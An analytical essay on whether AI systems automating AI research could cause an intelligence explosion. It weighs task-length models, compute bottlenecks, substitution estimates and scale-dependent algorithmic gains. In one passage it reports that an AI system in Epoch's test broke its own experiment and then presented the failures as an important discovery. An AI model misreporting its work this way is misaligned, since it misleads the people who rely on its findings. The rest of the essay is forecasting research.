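| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
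| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

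### If the tail is fatter

Tadepalli fits k to only 15 tasks, the ones in METR's set that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. METR has another 26 tasks that it believes would take at least eight hours, but nobody has produced a successful timed attempt at them. The fitted curve also has to cover research projects that occupy a team for six months, far longer than any task used in the fit.

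The estimate also depends on where the tail starts. If Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, the human share would fall to a hundredth of its size in a little under two years with a k of 1.31, and in about four and a half years with a k of 0.52. His highest estimate of k, 1.87, comes from work by experienced open-source programmers. Researchers had asked them to submit jobs of two hours or less, so the sample contains few long tasks.

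Tadepalli's two fits above four hours also suggest that METR's set lacks long tasks. The fitted index is 1.31 for hours of work and 1.74 for the number of tasks, a difference of 0.43. In an exact Pareto distribution, the index for hours would be lower by 1, because long tasks account for a larger share of hours than of tasks. Missing long tasks would shrink this difference. If 1.74 is right, the index for hours should be 0.74, and each doubling would automate about 40% of the remaining work.

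The table shows what capability returns would be for different values of k and σ, with Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged. It includes the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks in the wider economy.

| k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Returns at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 0.53 | 0.76 | 1.37 |
| 0.74 | 40% | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.95 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 1.35 | 1.92 | 3.45 |
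| 1.87 | 73% | 1.92 | 2.74 | 4.92 |

At Tadepalli's σ, capability returns stay above 1 even with the fattest of these tails, and efficiency remains the tighter constraint. At a σ of 0.3, a k of 0.52 prevents an explosion however efficient AI researchers become. The ranges he simulated include both fat tails and low values of σ, which helps explain why capability was the lower of the two in a fifth of his simulations. His case for efficiency as the likelier constraint is reasonable, but it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured for real AI research.

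### Task length and difficulty

Even a perfect fit would be of limited use if a task's length were a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR defines length as the typical time of the people who succeed at the task, so a task that most experts fail but the others finish in an hour counts as a one-hour task. In METR's largest group of tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded. Some important research decisions, such as whether to abandon a line of work, may also take an expert only a few minutes.

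The sharp cutoff at the horizon is a simplification too. Tadepalli justifies it with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work. Under this model, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks and a quarter of the time on 32-hour tasks. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. The share of research that AI can do today therefore depends heavily on how much failure a laboratory can tolerate. The estimate of returns depends much less on that tolerance. It uses only the growth rate of the horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time at 80% reliability as at 50%.

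Real research is also messier than METR's tests. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and the average task has 3.2, while none has more than 8. Its tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and they require little outside context. A time horizon measured on real research would probably be shorter. Capability returns would be lower if the horizon grew more slowly on messy work, but unchanged if it grew equally fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still considers METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

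Tadepalli also admits that his model includes inference compute for running AI researchers but not compute for experiments. A laboratory could therefore meet both his conditions and still be limited by having too few chips to test ideas. He acknowledges that his data on staff and efficiency come from different periods.

The model also excludes full automation, because a Pareto tail never ends. If AI did learn every task, humans would no longer limit research, and only the efficiency condition would matter, as in the earlier calculations of r. The model also doesn't treat superhuman ability as a separate kind of progress. An AI system that chose research projects better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore cannot produce the explosion from superhuman judgement that some forecasts predict.

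### What people still do

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how much research work AI has taken over. Favaro and Wright (2026), in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, divided the company's model research and development into 378 categories of task. They weighted each category by the staff time it takes and rated how far Claude had automated it. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), the results for August 2026 were:

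| Claude's role | Share of research work |
|---|---|
| Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| Leads the work | 26% |
| Collaborates or does more | Over 90% |

These figures give very different values of α depending on what counts as being able to do a task. If Claude must lead the work, α is 0.26, and unlimited copies of Claude could raise research effort by a factor of 1.4 at a σ of 0, or 2.2 at a σ of 0.61. If collaboration is enough, α is at least 0.9, and the limit is at least 10 at a σ of 0, or 367 at a σ of 0.61. If only full autonomy counts, α is zero. In Tadepalli's model, AI can either do a task or not, but most of Anthropic's work falls in between, because people do it faster with Claude's help but can't hand it over to Claude.

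Outsiders cannot check the ratings, because Anthropic published only the totals. A list of the categories and their ratings would show whether the work that Claude does not lead consists of long projects, as the Pareto model predicts, or of short decisions that need good judgement. It would also let outsiders estimate directly how quickly the tail is shrinking.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this forecast and notes that it agrees with other methods. The forecast is plausible if the remaining tasks resemble those Claude has already learned. If they are harder, progress could slow as Claude's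 share of the work approaches 100%, and the last few per cent have the most effect on how much the need for human work limits research.

METR has looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's finding deserves some weight because the evaluators had unusual access, but outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly it rules out a long tail.

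Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own work, which is research and analysis about AI rather than training new systems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six systems in November against Epoch's standard for its employees. None met it, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In an earlier round of the test, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The systems did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the systems it was testing to finish their answers, so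 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the systems' abilities. A mistake like this can make a project's conclusion wrong even when the system completes most of the steps.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these results had a person submitted it, so someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. But the test understates progress in one respect, because removing tasks that AI can already do makes the remaining ones look hard. Epoch dropped a chart-making task, for example, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. The test is also small, with 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

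### Research judgement

Many of the remaining tasks call for judgement, or taste. Anthropic says that humans still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end. People disagree about whether this advantage will last or whether judgement is the next skill that AI will learn.

Anthropic tried to measure the gap in smaller decisions. Its staff collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive step before correcting course. They showed various versions of Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the researcher had proposed the better step. It chose the AI's step 51% of the time for the best version from November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April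 2026.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The comparison between versions of Claude is more informative, since they all faced the same moments. But with only 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, and one version of Claude may favour the kind of suggestion that another would make. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

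Those who expect AI to learn judgement can point to this trend and to skills that once seemed out of reach, such as Anthropic's examples of explaining why a joke is funny and reasoning about what other people believe. Anthropic also reports that its coding agent's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although Claude was again the judge. It argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Major new ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

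The argument that the gap will last starts from the difference between choosing the next step and choosing what to work on for a year. A researcher can often tell within hours whether a debugging step was sensible, but may need months to learn whether a research programme was worth pursuing. Evidence about the first kind of decision may be a poor guide to the second. Anthropic accepts that more compute and data might never produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. In that case, closing the gap could take a new idea on the scale of the Transformer, the kind of idea that AI without good judgement would be least likely to find.

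Anthropic argues that AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good taste, because people could set the direction, which is a small part of the work, and let Claude do the rest. Tadepalli's model supports only part of this claim. If people always had to do 5% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour could still multiply research effort by 20 if σ were 0 and by about 2,200 if it were 0.61. But because the human share would have stopped shrinking, capability returns would be zero, and growth would eventually slow as ideas became harder to find.

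## Experiments: whether more thinking can replace computing power

An AI system with excellent research judgement would still be wrong about some of its ideas, and it would have to test them to find out which. Machine learning is a largely empirical subject, and researchers can seldom prove in advance that a change to a training method will help. The number of ideas that a laboratory can test in a month is roughly:

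ideas tested = experiment compute ÷ compute per test

Research labour does not appear in this formula. Suppose the imagined laboratory's chips can run 10,000 tests a month and its million AI researchers each have one idea a month. The chips can test 1% of the ideas. A second million researchers would lower that share to 0.5% without adding any tests. They would speed up progress only by making tests use less computing power or by learning more from each one.

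People inside AI companies describe a similar constraint. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", because AI has removed the shortage of code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario for complete self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace.

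### How laboratories divide their compute

Companies rarely disclose how they use their chips. The best-known figure, that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, is an outside estimate. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute that year, plus $1 billion on research compute, an expense its accounts spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It added the two amounts because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research. It estimated that about $0.5 billion of the $5 billion total paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

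The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generating training data, and other development work, so the 90% is an upper limit on the share spent on experiments.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
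|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are left out of the final runs. These are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while researchers wait for results or fix errors.

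EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to the company's figures. EconoTimes does not report whether the 12% includes experiments that AI agents start or only the compute used to run the agents. If it covers only the agents, Anthropic could run about eight times as many before they used all its R&D compute and left none for experiments.

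All these companies evidently value experiments highly. But they divided their budgets this way while expert thought was scarce and expensive, so their spending does not show how many experiments they would need if thought were almost free.

### Better researchers with the same chips

In his note for Forethought, Davidson answers the compute objection partly by arguing that AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Smarter researchers could pick more promising ideas, design more informative experiments, and stop experiments early when they are failing. He argues that a washing-machine factory has far less to gain from such improvements.

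A simple example shows roughly how large the gains might be. Suppose one idea in 20 works and every full test uses the same amount of computing power. Researchers who always knew which ideas would work could get 20 times as many successes from the same chips. If they couldn't tell in advance but could recognise and stop a failing test a tenth of the way through, the average test would use about 15% of the computing power of a full one, and the chips could run about seven times as many tests.

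A sceptic can answer that these gains run out, because better selection adds nothing once every test succeeds. The example ignores the possibility that smarter researchers might also think of ideas with larger payoffs, so 20 is not a strict limit. But researchers learn which ideas are promising partly from earlier experiments, and an AI system that ran fewer experiments would have less to learn from.

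So far, AI seems to have increased the demand for experiments. Tadepalli quotes Anthropic staff who say that they can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which succeed, and that Claude lets them try many more experiments at once. One would expect this if labour and compute are complements, but it is weaker evidence about future systems, which may choose experiments much better than Claude does now.

Faster thinking has a more obvious limit, because it shortens the time between experiments but not the experiments themselves. If a project alternates between a week of thinking and a week of training, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve its length. The laboratory could finish each run sooner by using more chips, but that would leave fewer for other runs.

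Ho and Whitfill, in their article calling for experiments on the question, point out that the usual growth equation implies that enough copies of Alec Radford could make infinite progress in five minutes. In practice, the copies would have to wait for results and make some discoveries one after another. Ho and Whitfill describe a correction by the economist Phil Trammell, which treats the current level of software as a complement to research effort, so that a large, sudden increase in researchers cannot immediately improve software far beyond that level. The correction makes the equation more realistic but also harder to estimate.

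### Whether cheaper experiments are enough

Davidson also expects more efficient software to let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability.

The sceptic replies that tests on older models are of little use. Researchers need to know what will work in the best models, so they need "near-frontier" experiments. Davidson's example is a test that uses 1% of a laboratory's compute. When software improves, the laboratory's best model improves too, and a near-frontier test still takes 1% of the chips, so the laboratory can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its software becomes.

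Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a ratio:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

More efficient software increases effective research and training compute by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. The multiplier x accounts for learning from smaller tests.

Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it once could. If these experiments limited progress, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly, but he sees no sign that they did.

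This is a good argument against the strict view that nothing can replace a near-frontier experiment. Claiming that rapid growth in research staff hid the slowdown would not save that view, because it would mean that labour can make up for missing experiments. A stronger objection is that a slowdown might have gone unnoticed, since Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for a steady rate of software progress quite weak. The world total may also be the wrong thing to count. A few companies make the most advanced models, and no published figures show whether each of them can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before.

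### What small experiments can predict

Researchers would not need near-frontier experiments if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. If they can learn what they need from a test at a thousandth of full size, x in Whitfill and Wu's ratio is 1,000, and the compute for one full-size run is enough for 1,000 useful tests.

That would make research much faster but would not keep it accelerating. A fixed x multiplies the number of experiments only once, and Whitfill and Wu show that it changes neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. For experiments to keep up with a growing number of AI researchers, the smallest useful test would have to keep shrinking relative to the best model. If tests start at a thousandth of full size and the number of researchers doubles ten times, the tests would have to shrink to about a millionth of full size.

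Prediction already works well for some purposes. Kaplan calls pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, an excellent research tool for forecasting the model's strength at that point. But loss does not capture the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so researchers cannot use it to tell whether a new method for that stage will succeed.

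Current practice suggests that small tests still leave a lot of doubt. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the head of Anthropic's research on scaling says that promising experiments go to the people planning the big training runs, who want to reduce uncertainty before they commit the compute. Epoch AI also warns that much of the measured progress in efficiency may come from a few methods that help more in larger runs. Small tests would tend to undervalue those methods.

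AI researchers could improve prediction by finding better theories of how models behave as they get larger, but nobody knows by how much. Davidson's reply works only if tests can keep getting smaller, which is a much stronger requirement than being able to learn something from small tests.

### How high a top speed is plausible

Davidson also thinks most of the top speeds implied by studies of other industries are too low. Economists' estimates of ρ in those industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI progress to between roughly 2 and 100 times its present pace if the supply of chips never grew.

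One way to check this is to multiply the possible savings. If stopping tests early, making them smaller and writing faster code each cut the computing power an experiment needs by two-thirds, the same chips could run 27 times as many experiments. That is close to the 30-fold maximum below which Davidson begins to have doubts. But the savings may overlap, because stopping a test early saves little computing power if the test is already very small.

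A sceptic can also accept that the top speed is low, which Davidson calls a viable response that deserves more study. Neither side has measured the savings. Even if the factor of 27 were right, it would show only that the top speed is high. A laboratory can cut waste from its experiments only until none is left, so progress could become many times faster than today without continuing to accelerate.

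### Two ways to count an experiment

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other inside AI companies. They collected yearly data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. They assumed people did all the thinking during this period.

Their method also assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will get its research done. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, the company should buy more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly it responds:

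ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

A 10% rise in relative wages increases compute per employee by 10% if σ is 1 and by about 28% if σ is 2.58. Each company has its own constant, which controls for lasting differences between companies.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first uses this equation unchanged, and the second replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds the size of training runs to the equation.

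| Input combined with labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error from simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

If σ is 2.58, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of chips does not cap the pace of research. The model does not allow a σ below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

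The same purchases can support both results. Suppose the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and the largest training runs become four times as big. A company keeps the same staff and buys four times as much research compute. Measured in raw compute, σ is 2, because the company buys four times as much at half the price. But a near-frontier experiment now uses four times as much compute, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs as many of these experiments as before with the same staff, so it hasn't switched away from the more expensive input, and σ measured this way is 0.

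The real data follow this pattern. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI used the same reported amounts but found that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of total R&D compute, which would make the rest about nine times as large as final training. A constant error in the ratio would leave both estimates of σ unchanged, because it would affect only the constant in the equation, but both could change if the true ratio varied over the decade.

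The assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. The data therefore can't be used to measure how companies respond when they can run more or fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, since their figure for research compute is just a third of training compute. Relative wages can then explain only the number of staff. In effect, the calculation tests whether companies with the same training compute had fewer employees when wages were high relative to the price of computing, and it finds almost no relationship. This is little evidence about whether thought can replace experiments. The equation's close fit is not reassuring either, because it accounts for 98% of the variation partly by using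 training compute to predict itself.

Adding training compute to the equation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu suggest this is a reason to doubt the raw-compute version, because the estimate should not have changed if that version were correct. But using training compute twice could cause much of the fall by itself, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either version.

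The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include product and operations staff, some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the paper reuses the previous year's training compute for years without a major new model. It reports 27 yearly observations, but the periods it lists add up to 25. Four companies are also too few for reliable standard errors.

Even with perfect figures, causation would be hard to establish. A company that expects a breakthrough may raise salaries, hire people and rent more chips all at once. The link between wages and compute would reflect the company's optimism as well as its ability to substitute one input for the other. Nearly everything in the data also rose together over the decade, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from a general expansion.

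### How far fixed compute lowers the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill asked what happens to r, the returns to research, if compute for experiments stops growing. They used the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which a shortage of compute slows research but never sets a ceiling. If w is the weight on compute, the corrected value is:

corrected r = (1 − w) × r

They estimated w from spending, because in a competitive market compute's share of a research budget should equal w. They put that share between 59% and 75% and used two-thirds, which cuts every estimate of r to a third. Their estimate from OpenAI's staff and budgets falls from 0.95 to about 0.32.

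The weight, w, matters a great deal. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so w is only 0.45. The table applies different weights to the estimates Ho and Whitfill made from counts of published papers.

| Weight on compute (w) | Original r needed for an explosion | Language models, originally 1.89 | Computer vision, originally 1.26 |
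|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Greenblatt's model) | 1.8 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill's choice) | 3.0 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

With Ho and Whitfill's weight, all the central estimates fall below 1. The result is not quite decisive, because the correction would lower the top of their range for language models from 3.21 to 1.07, which is still above 1.

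The correction is too small if labour and compute are complements, because no value of r would then produce an explosion, as Ho and Whitfill note. It is unnecessary if better software reduces the compute that useful experiments need as quickly as it increases the number of AI researchers. Whether researchers need near-frontier experiments therefore matters more than the exact value of w.

### Trials that could settle the question

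Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already got most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments on AI research itself. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each one improves the software. Researchers could also check how many methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Other tests would separate gains due to better training data from gains due to better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most progress came from data.

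The trial of compute budgets would need to give teams very different amounts of compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, a team with a tenth of the usual compute should work at 32% of the normal pace if ρ is 0, and at 24% if ρ is −0.4. Differences in talent between teams could easily hide that gap. With a hundredth of the usual compute, the predictions are 10% and 4%, which are easier to tell apart. That cut would also raise the ratio of labour to compute 100-fold, far more than the changes that industrial studies cover. The teams would have to work separately so that those with less compute couldn't copy what the others had learned.

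The main obstacle to these experiments is cost, because testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that scale, which few organisations can afford. Using AI agents as the researchers would at least make it cheap to vary the amount of labour along with compute.

No laboratory appears to have published a trial of this kind by early December 2026. This year's evidence comes from observing companies whose compute and labour changed for other reasons.

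One approach is to compare companies with different amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments. These companies can also learn from the leaders, so keeping up would not by itself show that clever research had replaced compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, and note that followers can skip experiments whose results are already known.

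Another approach is to follow one company over time. METR's evaluators found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Tadepalli objects that this leaves out experiment compute. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible company will also double the compute they use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, labour would then get 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in those proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the other 20% unexplained.

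The calculation assumes that Anthropic could add compute without paying more for each extra unit. If the price rises steeply, the company will have added less compute, and AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute before AI's share of the credit, compared with compute's, reached 80%. He also suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra experiments because AI made them worth running. If so, the two accounts describe the same events and differ only in how they divide the credit.

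METR's evaluators saw no serious shortage of experiment compute over the following year, but Anthropic's supply of chips is growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose compute budget quadruples every year can speed up its research without replacing experiments with more thinking.

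Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how fast research compute grew. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and let independent auditors check the figures. They aim to slow AI development by limiting the share that goes to improving capabilities. Economists could also use these figures to replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio with real data and to check whether Anthropic expanded its experiments as much as Tadepalli supposes.

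## Improvements that appear only in larger training runs

A growing supply of chips allows more experiments and larger training runs. Some changes to training methods are *scale-dependent improvements*, meaning their benefit grows with the size of the run. Researchers measure this benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute the old method would need to produce an equally good model.

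In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model to process each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the older design in a training run of 10^20 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that adopted the design for the smaller run and then bought enough chips for the larger one would see its measured efficiency rise another 3.6-fold without discovering anything new.

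The imagined laboratory cannot buy more chips. If its runs stay at 10^20 operations, the design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1. This matters for r, the returns to research, because the simplest estimates divide efficiency growth by growth in research effort. Suppose past data give an r of 1.2, but a third of the efficiency growth came from methods that improved as runs got larger. Without that third, r is 0.8, which implies a slowdown instead of the predicted explosion.

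### Retraining the older designs

A team led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that language models had become about 22,000 times more efficient to train over roughly ten years, with efficiency doubling every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side to try to find out which innovations were responsible (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

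The researchers began with a small Transformer and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. These parts included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method for tracking word order. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps less than doubled the compute needed. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, a common language model design before the Transformer arrived in 2017, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

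To see how the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They fitted the same kind of curve to each design:

avoidable error = constant × compute^(−a)

Avoidable error is the model's error in predicting text, minus the part that no model could remove.

| Design | a | Fall in avoidable error with ten times the compute |
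|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |
| Transformer with older parts | 0.089 | 19% |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer parts save a similar proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM falls further behind as runs grow. It needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times to reach a lower one. At the scale of training runs in 2017, the curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much.

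The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule for allocating compute. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, researchers found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more and more in very large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of testing it.

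Together the results give very different rates of progress for small and large runs:

| Size of run | Total efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | About 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

In the larger runs, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Someone who trained only small models would have gained less from ten years of better algorithms than from ten years of better chips, which improve about 32-fold in that time if they follow Moore's law.

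The exact totals are very uncertain. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 operations, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates the curves about 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference in slope between the Transformer and the LSTM were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. There is stronger evidence that the gap widens with scale, because Gundlach and colleagues observed this within the range of sizes they trained.

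The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 2.5-fold a year, which suggests that progress in smaller runs has been faster than 1.3-fold a year. The growth of training runs cannot have inflated the GPT-2 figure, because the target stayed the same and the runs that reached it got smaller. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers cannot explain it either, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. Better training data may explain part of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their total, and their list of innovations ends in 2023. But researchers made these gains while their budgets for experiments were growing, so even the GPT-2 figure does not show how fast progress would be on fixed hardware.

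### Progress that depends on the baseline

Scale-dependent improvements also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but without any new discoveries. They assume that mixture of experts doubles efficiency at every scale, so the models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Yet their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year.

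The assumption about mixture of experts may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but either would mean that scale-dependent methods were responsible for even more of past progress.

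Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's results to compare training runs that grew from 2017 to 2025 with runs that stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold for the growing runs, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold for the fixed-size runs, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would need another discovery of that size to sustain even the slower pace.

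An improvement that appears only in larger training runs might be hard to recognise, because small tests can undervalue it or even make it look harmful. Larger runs make good ideas easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would lose this help.

But Forethought also argues that the next set of methods could be much richer than earlier ones, if each increase in scale makes a new set worth finding. AI researchers who took over at a scale that people had barely explored might make many discoveries before they ran out. This is a good reason not to treat past rates as a firm limit. It is weaker support for an explosion, because the laboratory would be using up one set of methods without gaining another, and nobody knows how large that set is. Davidson and Houlden allow for this loss separately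 when they lower their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7.

### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress itself as a product of growing compute. Their model has two parts:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

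F is an unspecified function. The second line is the long-run form of the usual growth equation, with experiment compute in place of research effort. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates between 2019 and 2025. Given those trends, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute starts to grow half as fast, the time horizon does too.

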